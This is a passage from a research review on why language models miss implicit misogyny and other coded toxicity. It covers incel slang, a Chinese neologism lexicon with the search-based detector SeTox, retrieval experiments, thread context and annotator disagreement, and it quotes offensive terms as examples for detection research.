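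Chinese slang also changes quickly and varies by platform. Ren, Zhao and colleagues note in *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) that the same sentence can express very different intentions on Weibo, Douyin and Zhihu. A definition taken from one site may therefore not apply on another.

### What LLMs know of incel vocabulary

Incel forums are a useful test of the explanation because their users readily coin words. Gothard, Dewhurst and colleagues (2021), in *The incel lexicon*, traced the vocabulary in about three million Reddit comments and documented how coded misogynist terms became normal there. *A Lexicon for Studying Radicalization in Incel Communities* (2024) describes blended words as characteristic of this vocabulary and argues that coining them earns users recognition from other members. If so, users have a reason to keep inventing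 words even where no moderator is trying to stop them.

Incels often use these words to refer to women. Yoder, Perry and colleagues (2023), in *Identity Construction in a Misogynist Incels Forum*, studied 6.2 million comments posted between 2017 and 2021. Almost a quarter of the mentions of women used derogatory terms specific to the community, such as "femoids". The researchers first searched for mentions of any identity group with a general list of 19,050 terms and found 6.46 million. Adding the forum's own terms raised the total to 8.91 million, so the general list had missed more than a quarter of the mentions.

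Many of the coinages reuse the same parts. The ending "-cel" marks a type of incel, and Yoder and colleagues found over 1,500 different words containing "cel". Of the 1,401 incel terms that an expert confirmed for de Kock and colleagues, 570 contained one of seven parts, such as "cel", "chad" or "maxx". These shared parts make the words easier to recognise. Llama 3.3 scored an F1 of 80% when deciding whether a word was incel language, but 71% once the researchers removed the words with those parts. The parts did not always help Llama understand a word, and it sometimes explained words ending in "-cel" as referring to excelling.

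In the most direct test of knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B had to define 300 incel terms. When the prompt contained only the term and an explanation of in-group language, 44.7% of its definitions were correct. When the prompt also named the forum and its ideology and included ten posts containing the term, 90.3% were correct. Most of the errors with the shorter prompt therefore came from missing information, not from an inability to work out a term's meaning from its uses.

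However, a moderator's LLM normally sees one comment, and a single example post improved results only slightly over the instructions alone. Examples can also mislead a model. "Apache" can refer to a transphobic joke about identifying as an attack helicopter, but all ten posts the researchers supplied for it were about real helicopters. The figures also measure only whether Llama could define a term. Incels use their slang for harmless subjects too, so a correct definition is not enough to tell whether a comment is hostile.

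One possible cause of these gaps is that developers often remove toxic text from training data so that LLMs are less likely to produce it. De Kock and colleagues suggest that this also removes text from which an LLM could learn the vocabulary. They did not test this by comparing LLMs trained with and without such text.

Unfamiliar words can also change a model's verdict when they do not change the meaning of the sentence. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a neologism of the same meaning. A detector that understood both versions should give them the same label. Six of the 20 models changed their label more than 10% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 9.4% of the time. Perspective API, an older classifier, changed only 2.9% of its labels, fewer than most of the LLMs, and had the highest macro-F1 of all. These were general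 neologisms, such as "doomscrolling", and some of the changes may come from sensitivity to any new wording rather than from ignorance of the word.

### A lexicon of toxic neologisms

Cui and colleagues built the largest test of the explanation, a lexicon of 974 Chinese terms that look harmless but have acquired a toxic use. They trace the terms to four origins:

- **Online communities**, including games and forums. "Vegetable dog", for instance, is a gaming term for an inexperienced player.
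- **Media and entertainment.** A film popularised "big smarty" as a mocking name for someone who thinks himself a genius.
- **Public events.** "The N-th Room", the name of a criminal case, became a reference to sexual violence.
- **Culture and folk usage.** "Motorcycle" can describe a fussy person.

The researchers collected candidates from online meme encyclopaedias, earlier datasets of toxic Chinese, and Weibo comments on contentious subjects such as gender and food safety. They used a small LLM, Qwen3-8B, to pick out the suspicious terms in the Weibo comments.

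To tell an established insult from one person's odd use of a word, they then searched Google for each term and gave the top nine results from the first page to a larger LLM, Qwen3-Max. They asked it whether the term was harmless or belonged to one of five risk types: derogatory attacks, sensitive topics, immoral behaviour, adult content and illegal activities. A term counted as toxic only if its harmful meaning was visible in those results. Four annotators, drawn from the authors and their colleagues, checked the terms in two rounds and discussed the disputed ones.

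This rule excludes private jokes and misreadings. It also excludes the newest slang and terms used only in small communities, which an LLM is least likely to know.

### Training a model to search first

Cui and colleagues used about half of the lexicon to train SeTox, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that can search the web. It has 7 billion parameters and works as follows:

1. It reads the comment and picks out any word that may have a new or hidden meaning.
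2. It looks that word up on Google.
3. It reads the results and fits the meaning it finds back into the sentence.
4. It labels the comment safe or unsafe and gives an explanation.

If no word looks suspicious, the model gives its verdict immediately. The training set had 1,595 examples. In 484 of them, a neologism made the sentence unsafe. Another 511 contained a harmless neologism, so that the model would not learn to treat every unfamiliar word as unsafe. The other 600 had no neologisms, and half were safe and half unsafe. For the examples with neologisms, the researchers supplied the right search term and its results. They gave Qwen3-Max the correct labels and had it write the explanations.

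The main test had 490 unsafe sentences and 134 safe ones, all containing neologisms. The researchers asked the original Qwen2.5-7B to define each term, and annotators marked the term as known if the definition captured its new meaning. The table shows the share of unsafe sentences that each detector caught. None of the LLMs used for comparison could search.

| Detector | All unsafe | Known terms | Unknown terms |
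|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 5.9% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 56.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% | 71.3% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.8% | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8% | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| SeTox, trained without search | 87.6% | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| SeTox | 92.9% | 91.7% | 94.1% |

The row for Qwen2.5-7B is the best evidence that knowledge matters, because the sentences were split by whether that model could define their terms. The model caught 19 percentage points more of the sentences with known terms than of those with unknown terms. But it still missed 29% of the sentences with known terms, so knowing a word was often not enough. The split is only a rough guide for the other detectors, since GPT-4o or Gemini may know different terms.

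GPT-4o correctly judged 93% of a separate set of comments without neologisms, compared with 65% of the sentences with them. The accuracy of the safety filter Llama Guard 3 fell from 68% to 25%, barely above the 21% it would have scored by calling every sentence in the neologism test safe.

Search accounts for only a small part of SeTox's improvement. Training without search raised detection from 62.1% to 87.6%, and search added only about five points. As the explanation predicts, search helped more with unknown terms, adding nine points there and one on known terms. Memorised definitions are unlikely to explain the gain from training, because the 484 training terms and the 490 test terms add up to the whole lexicon and so apparently do not overlap.

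The model may instead have learned to flag words that do not fit their sentences. The insult "ice deep underground" sounds, in Chinese, like "mentally ill". The version trained without search correctly marked a sentence containing it as unsafe, but explained that it described someone emotionally cold. Cui and colleagues do not report how often this version wrongly flagged safe sentences, so it is hard to tell how much of its success came from flagging more sentences overall. The published scores imply that SeTox with search wrongly flagged only two of the 134 safe sentences.

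Some terms do seem to require a search. "Spring mountain philosophy" mocks people who scheme against the interests of their group, and it arose from a Chinese television gala in February 2024. Without search, Qwen2.5-7B, whose training data ends in October 2023, invented a meaning for the phrase and misjudged a sentence containing it. SeTox found the meaning online and judged the sentence correctly.

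Even when SeTox recognized what a term meant, it did not always label the comment correctly. In one sentence, it identified the derogatory sense of "little fairy" but labelled the comment safe because the surrounding words were about acting cute. In another, it correctly interpreted "calcium tablets" as "gay films" and labelled the sentence safe. The researchers counted this as an error because distributing such films is illegal in China. This error concerned the law, and a platform elsewhere would probably also treat the sentence as safe.

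That case also shows that the test is far from a measure of gender-targeted toxicity. The five risk types include political allusions, drugs and gambling, and Cui and colleagues give no separate figures for gender. The test's design also favors SeTox. Cui and colleagues added a term to the lexicon only if its toxic meaning appeared on the first page of Google results, and SeTox searches Google, so it could nearly always find the meaning, which is not guaranteed for the terms a moderator encounters.

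Qwen3-Max wrote the example sentences, with instructions to express toxicity only through the chosen term and to add no other insult or hostile tone. This isolates the effect of the word, but real comments often contain other clues. Qwen3-Max wrote both the training and test sentences, so SeTox may have learned how that model writes toxic sentences. Qwen3-Max also helped choose the terms, which makes its own score of 85.8% hard to compare with the others.

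Gemini 3 Flash came within about a point of SeTox without searching. Cui and colleagues attribute the better scores of newer LLMs to more recent knowledge. More recent knowledge probably contributes, but these LLMs may also be better at inference, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

### Looking up people, slang and feminist theory

Crescenzi and colleagues tested the explanation on misogyny specifically. They used retrieval, which means looking up outside text and giving it to an LLM together with the comment. The LLM was Llama-3.1-8B, and the comments came from ImplicIT-Mis and SBIC+, the Italian and English collections of implicit misogyny. The researchers tried three sources, each for a different kind of missing knowledge:

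- **Wikipedia**, for comments about particular people and events. The researchers indexed pages about people, feminism, femicide and violence against women, and searched the live site when the index had no match.
- **Wiktionary**, for slang. It supplied about 530 Italian entries and 22,000 English ones, including a category for incel terms.
- **Two books**, for ideas about how misogyny works. Kate Manne's *Down Girl* (2018) is a philosophical account of misogyny as a way of enforcing norms, and *Gender Hate Online* (2019) studies anti-feminist movements on the internet.

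To search Wikipedia, a program first extracts the names in the comment and, in the Italian collection, in the headline the comment responds to. It finds pages for those names and gives each sentence three points for mentioning the name, two for a word such as "femicide" or "harassment", and one for being among the first three sentences. It keeps at most eight sentences per page and three pages per name. It then compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and discards any sentence whose embedding is too different from the comment's.

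The process for slang is simpler. The program matches words in the comment to dictionary entries and keeps only the senses marked vulgar, derogatory or offensive. This helps with a word like "roastie", but it would also give the LLM an offensive definition when someone uses such a word innocently. The experiment could not measure these false alarms, because every comment in both collections is hostile. For the books, the program retrieves up to two short passages that closely resemble the comment.

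The table shows how often each source returned anything, and how the researchers rated the resulting explanations on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Source | Match found, Italian | Match found, English | Mean rating, Italian | Mean rating, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | – | – | 0.59 | 1.35 |
| Wikipedia | 87.4% | 3.4% | 0.66 | 1.08 |
| Slang dictionary | 9.7% | 57.1% | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| Feminist books | 29.6% | 40.8% | 0.93 | 1.36 |

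On ImplicIT-Mis, the highest recall was 0.891 without retrieval, 0.923 with the feminist books and 0.916 with the slang dictionary. The feminist books therefore helped detect about 36 more comments out of 1,120. Wikipedia was less useful. Recall was about 0.88 when the prompt was in Italian, although the search found a page for nearly nine in ten comments.

The most helpful source for the Italian comments was two books of theory, which contain general ideas about misogyny and are unlikely to explain who a person in an Italian news story is. This fits poorly with the view that LLMs mainly lack facts, because the comments are full of names from the news and an encyclopaedia should have helped most. The books may have supplied the missing premise, or they may just have surrounded the comment with text about misogyny, which could make an LLM more likely to answer "yes". Either effect would raise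 recall, so recall alone cannot distinguish them.

On SBIC+, Llama's recall fell from 0.966 without retrieval to 0.962 with Wikipedia, 0.806 with the slang dictionary and 0.723 with the feminist books. Crescenzi and colleagues suggest that the English posts need less background knowledge. That would explain why retrieval did not help, but not why Llama missed about 570 more posts with the books than without retrieval. Irrelevant passages may have made its classifications less accurate. Differences between the prompts may also explain some of the fall. The prompt without retrieval included three worked examples of misogyny, while the prompt for the books had two and the prompt for slang had one.

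The ratings of the explanations are more favourable to retrieval, at least in Italian. The two raters did not know which source had produced each explanation. All three sources improved the Italian average, and the overall gain was statistically significant, but the best average was still below 1, the score for an explanation that captures only part of the meaning. In English, retrieval made no significant difference.

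The raters also chose their preferred explanation for each of the 100 texts per language, which gave 200 choices in each language. In Italian, they chose an explanation based on retrieval 88 times and the one without retrieval 18 times. In English, the figures were 86 and 27. These totals exaggerate the advantage of retrieval, because up to three explanations with retrieval competed against one without it. It is fairer to compare how often the raters chose each explanation when it was available. By this measure, they chose the explanation based on the feminist books 41% of the time in Italian, against 22% for the one without retrieval. In English, the figures were 54% and 46%. The raters selected none of the explanations in 61 of the 200 Italian choices.

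Some individual cases fit the knowledge explanation well. One comment told Elena Cecchettin's family to keep a dignified silence. Without retrieval, Llama explained it as a complaint that the media exploit women to attract an audience. With the Wikipedia article on the murder, it identified the insult to women who speak publicly about their suffering. An English post asked, "makeup tell me about roasties, why do they wear the mask?" Llama first took "roasties" for something women might wear, but corrected this when given the dictionary entry.

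More often, the outside text seems to have helped Llama draw an inference. Crescenzi and colleagues counted 30 errors that retrieval had corrected in a selection of texts where it had done well. Thirteen were wrong inferences, six were missed irony, and only one was an unfamiliar reference. The count looks incomplete, since the researchers present the Cecchettin comment as a case of an unfamiliar reference but list none among the Italian corrections. It still suggests that missing knowledge and poor inference are hard to separate, because a relevant fact can make an inference easier.

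Retrieval can also find the right word without explaining the comment, as it did with the "roastie" who thought that women could be "forever alone". In an Italian case, a man wrote a sarcastic post about a woman who covers herself in loose clothes at night to be safe, complaining that not one breast was showing. A commenter replied that men can get beaten up for a single wrong word. The program retrieved a slang term for exposing one's breasts. The definition was accurate and matched the conversation, but it didn't explain the reply, which plays down women's fear of violence by presenting men as the real victims. A reader needs to know what the commenter was answering to see that.

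## The view that a comment cannot be judged without its thread

Some comments are hostile only as replies. Read alone, they look harmless or ambiguous, so nobody could label them reliably from their text. On this view, an LLM may miss the hostility even if it reasons well and can interpret every word in the comment, because it doesn't have the rest of the thread.

One comment in ImplicIT-Mis, the Italian collection of implicit misogyny, translates as "If only patriarchy existed". Read alone, it could be a sincere wish or a joke about people who have that wish. It appeared under a headline about Elena Cecchettin's speech on femicide, the killing of women because they are women. She had blamed patriarchy for such killings, including her sister's murder. Read as a reply to her, the comment dismisses her explanation by denying that patriarchy exists, and also suggests that patriarchy would be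 a good thing.

Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, give a starker example from Reddit. Read alone, "A brick is more effective" could be advice about building, but the comment before it said that a woman needed "a high-five in the face with a chair". Men can be targets too. "Found the short guy!" looked neutral to annotators until they saw that it answered a man who had mentioned his average height in an argument about seats.

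If the thread matters this much, people who see it should label comments differently from people who don't, and detectors should make fewer mistakes when given it. There is fairly strong evidence for the first prediction but mixed evidence for the second.

### Adding the headline

Crescenzi and colleagues tested this view using implicitly misogynistic comments. They had Llama-3.1-8B classify the comments in ImplicIT-Mis, first from the comment alone and then with the headline or post it replied to. The table shows the model's recall.

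| Language of the prompt | Comment alone | Comment and headline |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.771 | 0.891 |
| Italian | 0.838 | 0.865 |

Llama caught about 134 more comments when the English prompt included the headline and about 30 more when the Italian prompt did. However, the published English prompts also differ in the answer they ask for. The prompt without the headline asks for "YES or NO" but contains three examples with the answer "SÌ", Italian for yes. The prompt with the headline asks for "SI or NO", which matches its examples. The mismatch in the first prompt may account for some of the larger gain, so the Italian result is probably a better guide to the headline's effect.

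Even that gain is hard to interpret, because ImplicIT-Mis has no harmless comments. The articles all concern women, and a headline about femicide might make Llama more likely to answer yes whatever the comment means. A test with harmless comments under the same headlines would show whether this happened.

Providing the headline also didn't guarantee a correct explanation. Llama was given the headline along with the comment "If only patriarchy existed", and explained that patriarchy protects women from situations such as femicide. This captures the commenter's approval of patriarchy but misses the denial that patriarchy exists.

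### How the thread changes people's judgements

Yu and colleagues measured how context affects people's judgments, using 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments, each a parent comment and a reply. They found the pairs by searching for hate words in either comment. One group of annotators read the parent and then the reply, with a short delay to discourage skipping. Another group saw only the reply. Both groups labelled the reply as hate, neutral or counter-hate (a reply that challenges hate).

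| Label with the parent | Hate without it | Counter-hate without it | Neutral without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 57.4% | 8.4% | 34.2% |
| Counter-hate | 18.7% | 26.2% | 55.1% |
| Neutral | 9.7% | 8.1% | 82.2% |

About a third of the replies judged hateful in context were therefore judged neutral alone. The label changed for nearly four in ten of all the pairs. Some of these changes are probably ordinary disagreement, because different people labelled the replies in each condition. Yu and colleagues didn't have a second group label the replies under the same condition, which would have shown how much disagreement to expect.

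Reading the thread can also show that a comment which looks hateful is not. In one exchange, a man calls the women he deals with at work stupid and hate-filled, and someone replies, with a swear word, that he may be the problem. Annotators who saw only the reply labelled it hate, while those who saw both comments labelled it counter-hate. A detector given only the reply could penalise the person defending women.

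On Twitter, seeing the thread mainly made annotators less likely to label a tweet abusive. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had crowd workers label 8,018 tweets with the preceding messages and again, about three months later, without them. The workers labelled 18% of the tweets abusive without the thread and 10% with it. The correlation between swearing and the abusive label was also weaker in context, at 0.39 compared with 0.77 for isolated tweets.

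A thread can make a gender-targeted comment seem less toxic than it is. In one example, a man tells a friend that he plans to stop using a sexist slur for women, and the friend jokingly uses it in reply. Menini and colleagues, who give the example, say the thread makes the reply look like a joke between friends. The thread does show that the reply isn't an attack on the first man, but the slur still refers to women, who aren't part of the conversation.

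### Why detectors may show no benefit

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) provide the best-known evidence against this view in *Toxicity Detection*. They showed annotators 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. One group saw each comment alone, and another also saw its parent comment and the discussion title. Context changed the label of only 13 comments (5.2%), nine from harmless to toxic and four from toxic to harmless.

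They then trained classifiers on a larger set of 20,000 comments, half labelled with context and half without. Several classifiers also read the parent comment, but none gave a consistent improvement. The researchers measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one. Versions of BERT, a small language model, scored between 73% and 76% without the parent comment and between 73% and 75% with it. Perspective API rose from 79% to 82% when the researchers put the parent comment before the comment being judged, but the difference was not statistically significant.

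Pavlopoulos and colleagues attribute the result to how rarely comments depend on context, and they list random sampling as a limitation. A random sample can hide the benefit of context. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 random comments depend on their parent, and that reading the parent raises a detector's accuracy on those 50 from 40% to 60%. The detector gets ten more comments right, so its overall accuracy rises by one percentage point. On a test made up only of context-dependent comments, the same improvement would raise accuracy by 20 points.

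Only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in context were toxic, so each training set drawn from them had about 90 toxic comments and each test set about 30. A classifier could hardly learn from so few examples how a parent comment changes the meaning of a reply, and the test sets had too few to detect a modest gain from context.

The figure of 5.2% also understates how much context mattered for the toxic comments, because nearly all the others were harmless either way. Annotators with context marked 16 of the 250 comments as toxic, while annotators without context had judged nine of those harmless. The numbers are tiny, but context may matter for many hostile comments even if it is irrelevant to most comments.

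A year later, much of the same team tested the sampling explanation in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021). They showed each of 10,000 random comments from news sites, along with its parent comment, to five annotators. Ten earlier annotators had seen each comment alone. The majority label stayed the same for 94.7% of the comments, close to the earlier result.

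The researchers then looked at comments for which the share of annotators who saw toxicity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two conditions. Perspective's scores were closer to the annotators' judgements on these comments when it also received the parent, but the parent made no visible difference across all 10,000 comments, as the sampling explanation predicts. Perspective still made larger errors on the more context-dependent comments, with or without the parent, probably because its developers had trained it on labels from people who saw no context.

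Xenos and colleagues also found a way to collect more context-dependent comments. They trained a model to predict how much seeing the parent comment would change people's judgement, and used it to choose 250 comments from a pool of about two million. Of the chosen comments, 39.6% were context-dependent, compared with 17.2% of 250 random ones. Both shares are well above 5.2% because they also count shifts in opinion too small to change the majority label.

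Sampling doesn't explain every negative result. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) fine-tuned four small multilingual models on 7,388 English and Danish comment-reply pairs. About 15% of the replies were hateful, a far higher share than on Wikipedia. Adding the parent comment raised the best model's average F1 only from 81.6% to 82.0% and lowered another model's by two points. On the hateful replies alone, one model improved by two points and the other three got worse, one by 18 points.

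The models may have made poor use of the parent comment. They also had to decide whether each reply agreed with its parent, which seems impossible to do reliably without reading both. Yet including the parent raised F1 on that task by only one or two points in three models and lowered it in the fourth. If the parent barely helps with agreement, the lack of improvement in detecting hate is weak evidence that context doesn't matter. The definition of hate may also have reduced the benefit of context, because the guidelines of Dencker and colleagues emphasise insults, slurs and demeaning language, which are often visible in the reply itself.

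Other researchers have found larger gains. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists improvements of two to six F1 points from article titles, usernames and earlier comments. It also cites work in which generic context had little effect or made detection worse. Yu and colleagues found that neural networks did significantly better when given the parent comment, on pairs they had collected by searching for hate words. The benefit seems to depend on which comments are chosen and how well the detector can use the context.

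### Reddit threads with the implications written out

Most of these datasets record only whether a comment is hostile. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) also records what each comment implies in its thread. Its test set has just under 3,000 Reddit comments in Arabic, Dutch, English, German, Spanish and Turkish. The posts concern events such as the Russian invasion of Ukraine and the protests after the death of Mahsa Amini in Iran.

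The researchers split each discussion into chains of four to ten comments, each replying to the one before. They used GPT-4o to select the chains that seemed to contain hate speech, about 10% of the total. This gives the test set a higher share of hostile chains, but may exclude those whose only hostility was too subtle for GPT-4o to detect.

Three annotators per language read the post and the chain, then answered up to 25 questions about each comment. The main steps were:

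1. Decide whether the comment might be toxic, and whether it is counter-speech.
2. If it might be toxic, decide whether the only problem is an inappropriate word.
3. Otherwise, write the main toxic implication in one sentence.
4. Say whom it is about, which group they belong to, and whether the comment compares them with anyone else.
5. Say whether it concerns their circumstances, nature or behaviour, including any harm or dehumanisation.
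6. Record whether it is positive or negative, sarcastic or stereotyped, and about the past, present or future.
7. Judge how far the author believes it and wants it to be true, and how the general public and an expert would see it.

The last step helps distinguish kinds of hostility. A threat, for example, is a commitment to a future harm, while a claim that one group is superior counts as toxic only if an expert would reject it.

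One thread is about Ukrainian refugees who joined a Pride parade in Warsaw. A user objects to them taking part, and another replies with a comparison to rape. The first user answers that one situation is a crime and "The other is cultural imperialism". That sentence has no explicit target, but the annotators could tell from the thread that it criticised the Ukrainians at the parade.

Even with the thread, annotators often disagreed. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

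| Question | Arabic | Dutch | English | German | Spanish | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Might it be toxic? | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Is only the wording a problem? | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Whom is the implication about? | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| What kind of implication is it? | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Does it use a stereotype? | 0.07 | 0.17 | -0.15 | 0.35 | -0.01 | -0.33 |

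The last three rows cover only the comments in which all three annotators found an implication, 19 to 62 per language. Some of the disagreement arose because a comment can imply several things and each annotator wrote down only one. The annotators reviewed their answers on 47 English comments and decided that many of the differing answers were equally correct, though they may have been lenient in judging their own work.

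Schouten and colleagues then tested two models, giving both the whole chain. They used GPT-4o zero-shot and trained XLM-RoBERTa, a much smaller model, on about 125,000 other comments that GPT-4o had labelled. The table shows F1 scores across all six languages, weighted by how common each answer was.

| Task | GPT-4o | XLM-RoBERTa | Guessing by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might it be toxic? | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
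| Is there a toxic implication? | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| What kind of implication is it? | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

On the last task, both models did worse than guessing, partly because each implication they missed counted as another error. When the researchers scored only comments in which the model had found an implication, GPT-4o reached 0.49 and XLM-RoBERTa 0.48, compared with about 0.36 for guessing.

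The researchers also compared GPT-4o's full answers with those of the annotators on the 47 English comments. Ten matched an annotator's answer exactly, 13 came close, and another ten described something different. In the remaining 14 comments, GPT-4o found no implication, although all three annotators had. GPT-4o was given the thread every time, so missing context can't explain these failures. In some of the mismatches, its free-text description was right but it filled in the schema incorrectly.

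*ToxiREX* doesn't test the same comments without their threads, so it can't show how much the thread helped. Its scores also combine gender with many other group characteristics.

### What detectors usually receive

Researchers have studied the parent comment more than any other kind of context, because it is short and often settles what a reply refers to. A headline can do the same for a comment under a news article. Earlier comments can show who "they" are or whether two users are joking. Menini and colleagues distinguish the discussion from information about the comment's author and the author's network. An author's other posts may reveal a pattern of aggression, and close ties between users may suggest that their swearing is friendly.

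Dencker and colleagues report that most existing detectors judge a comment without its parent or thread, and *Context Matters* (2025) describes conversational context as often overlooked. The problem often starts with the training data, since many widely used datasets contain neither the earlier comments nor labels from people who had read them. Human moderators may see more context. Those at the Greek sports site Gazzetta followed entire threads, but the public dataset of their decisions omits the threads.

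More context takes time to read, and people don't always use it. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed annotators all the earlier comments, the annotators tended to ignore them. The researchers therefore showed only the parent comment and the discussion title, and asked whether the parent was more or less toxic than the reply. Xenos and colleagues suggest using their prediction model to flag comments whose parent moderators should read. The model can do this from the comment alone because some replies, such as "NO!!", are obviously incomplete.

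## The view that people disagree about the right label

In *Are Compliments Bad Now?*, Lagos Rojas, Genç and colleagues (2026) asked 135 people about an exchange in which a manager tells an employee that she should smile more and be warmer, though she has met all her targets. The participants rated whether it contained a gender microaggression, a subtle and often unintended slight. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the average answer was 3.04. A benchmark would still give the exchange a single label and mark an LLM wrong for choosing the other.

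Explanations based on inference, knowledge or context all depend on the benchmark's label being right. But if informed people disagree about a comment, an LLM's "error" may be a defensible reading of it. Such disagreement could explain many mistakes on disputed comments, but not those on comments whose meaning people agree on.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of labelling. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply a written rule regardless of their own opinions. If they disagree, either someone made a mistake or the rule was unclear. In descriptive labelling, each annotator gives a personal opinion and the researchers keep the disagreement as data. A platform needs prescriptive labels to enforce its policy, while a researcher needs descriptive ones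 to find out how many women find a comment demeaning. Many datasets mix the two, which makes it hard to tell what their labels mean.

To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
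| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not increase agreement. Zero-shot prompts often contain little more than such a definition, so they may leave an LLM as much room for interpretation.

Majority voting hides this kind of disagreement. Suppose two women and three men label two comments about women:

| Comment | Women who call it hostile | Men who call it hostile | Majority label |
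|---|---|---|---|
| A man calls a colleague "surprisingly technical" | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | Not hostile |
| A woman jokes about her own driving | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 | Hostile |

The two women agree with each other both times and lose both votes. A detector that matched their judgement perfectly would score zero, and the final labels alone would not show why. A third woman who agreed with them would tie both votes, and the result would depend on the researchers' tie-breaking rule.

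Keeping every annotator's opinion avoids this problem but creates others. Röttger and colleagues note that researchers can't easily tell a sincere difference of opinion from a careless answer. Researchers would also need dozens or even hundreds of annotators per comment to represent a group's views properly, and most datasets have only a few.

### Guidelines based on psychology

If unclear rules cause much of the disagreement, better rules should reduce it. Deligianni, Horne and Doumas (2026), in *Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language*, wrote guidelines based on psychological research into sexism. They argue that older guidelines often define misogyny by what a writer is trying to do, such as discredit or dominate women, which forces annotators to guess at intentions. Theirs ask annotators to look for particular beliefs in the text:

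| Belief or attitude | What a text might claim or imply |
|---|---|
| Hostile sexism | Women exploit men for their money |
| Benevolent sexism | Women depend on male protection |
| Gender essentialism | Biology gives men greater intelligence |
| Toxic masculinity | Crying makes someone less of a man |
| Gendered racism | Black women are aggressive by temperament |
| Post-feminism | Sexism is a thing of the past |
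| Backlash | Feminism has turned men into the oppressed sex |

Three annotators applied the guidelines to posts from four Reddit communities that discuss feminism or men's rights. Two of them labelled each post without knowing which community it came from. Their kappa was 0.68, compared with 0.48 for an earlier set of guidelines by Guest and colleagues. It was also higher than the kappa Muti, Emmery and colleagues achieved for their 13 social dynamics, although choosing among 13 categories is harder than making a yes-or-no decision. These comparisons are rough because the texts and annotators also differed.

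Deligianni and colleagues then gave three LLMs the posts with no guidelines, with Guest and colleagues' guidelines, or with their own. The table shows the macro-F1 scores.

| LLM | No guidelines | Guest and colleagues | Psychology-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The psychology-based guidelines improved all three LLMs' scores, but random guessing would score about 0.50. On the comments that Guest and colleagues had labelled, the same LLMs scored 0.90 to 0.93 with the matching guidelines, which mostly cover openly hostile sexism. Deligianni and colleagues conclude that LLMs have learned a mainstream view of misogyny that a prompt can't fully override.

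The prompt may also have been part of the problem. The annotators had the complete guidelines and a training meeting, while the LLMs had a short summary that another LLM had written. The researchers checked the summary, but it probably lacked details that would have helped with difficult posts.

A high kappa shows that the annotators could apply the rule consistently, including the part that treats claims about the oppression of men as misogyny, but it doesn't show that the rule is right. The guidelines allow discussion of men's problems, so stating that more men than women die by suicide isn't misogynistic under them, but blaming women's progress for it is. Many people would still reject the rule about backlash. An LLM that labels a backlash post harmless may understand the post but apply a narrower definition of misogyny.

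### Ten conversations at work

The exchange about smiling was one of ten short workplace dialogues that Lagos Rojas and colleagues used to compare people with LLMs. They adapted eight from accounts on a website where people describe microaggressions, and the other two were neutral. The raters were 44 men, 44 women and 47 non-binary people, along with seven LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which rated each dialogue ten times. People and LLMs received the same definition of a microaggression and had to explain their ratings.

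The table gives average ratings for three of the dialogues. In the first, a woman is waiting for a memo, and a man suggests she fax his colleague a picture of herself.

| Raters | "Fax him a picture" | Luck and diversity hiring | "Smile more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4.61 | 3.61 | 2.32 |
| Women | 4.61 | 3.55 | 3.07 |
| Non-binary people | 4.72 | 3.96 | 3.68 |
| LLMs | 5.00 | 4.73 | 4.66 |

People and LLMs mostly agreed about the picture but differed much more over the less obvious cases. Lived experience mattered as well as gender. On "smile more", non-binary people who had experienced gender microaggressions at work gave an average rating of 4.04, compared with 2.38 from men who hadn't. The LLMs' verdict is defensible because some people with relevant experience share it.

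The LLMs' certainty is harder to defend. All 560 LLM explanations of the eight adapted dialogues reported a microaggression, and only one mentioned any ambiguity, compared with about 8% of people's explanations. One participant, for instance, would probably have called "smile more" a microaggression if a man had said it. Lagos Rojas and colleagues argue that LLMs match an exchange to a general type of harm, while people consider who is speaking and in what circumstances.

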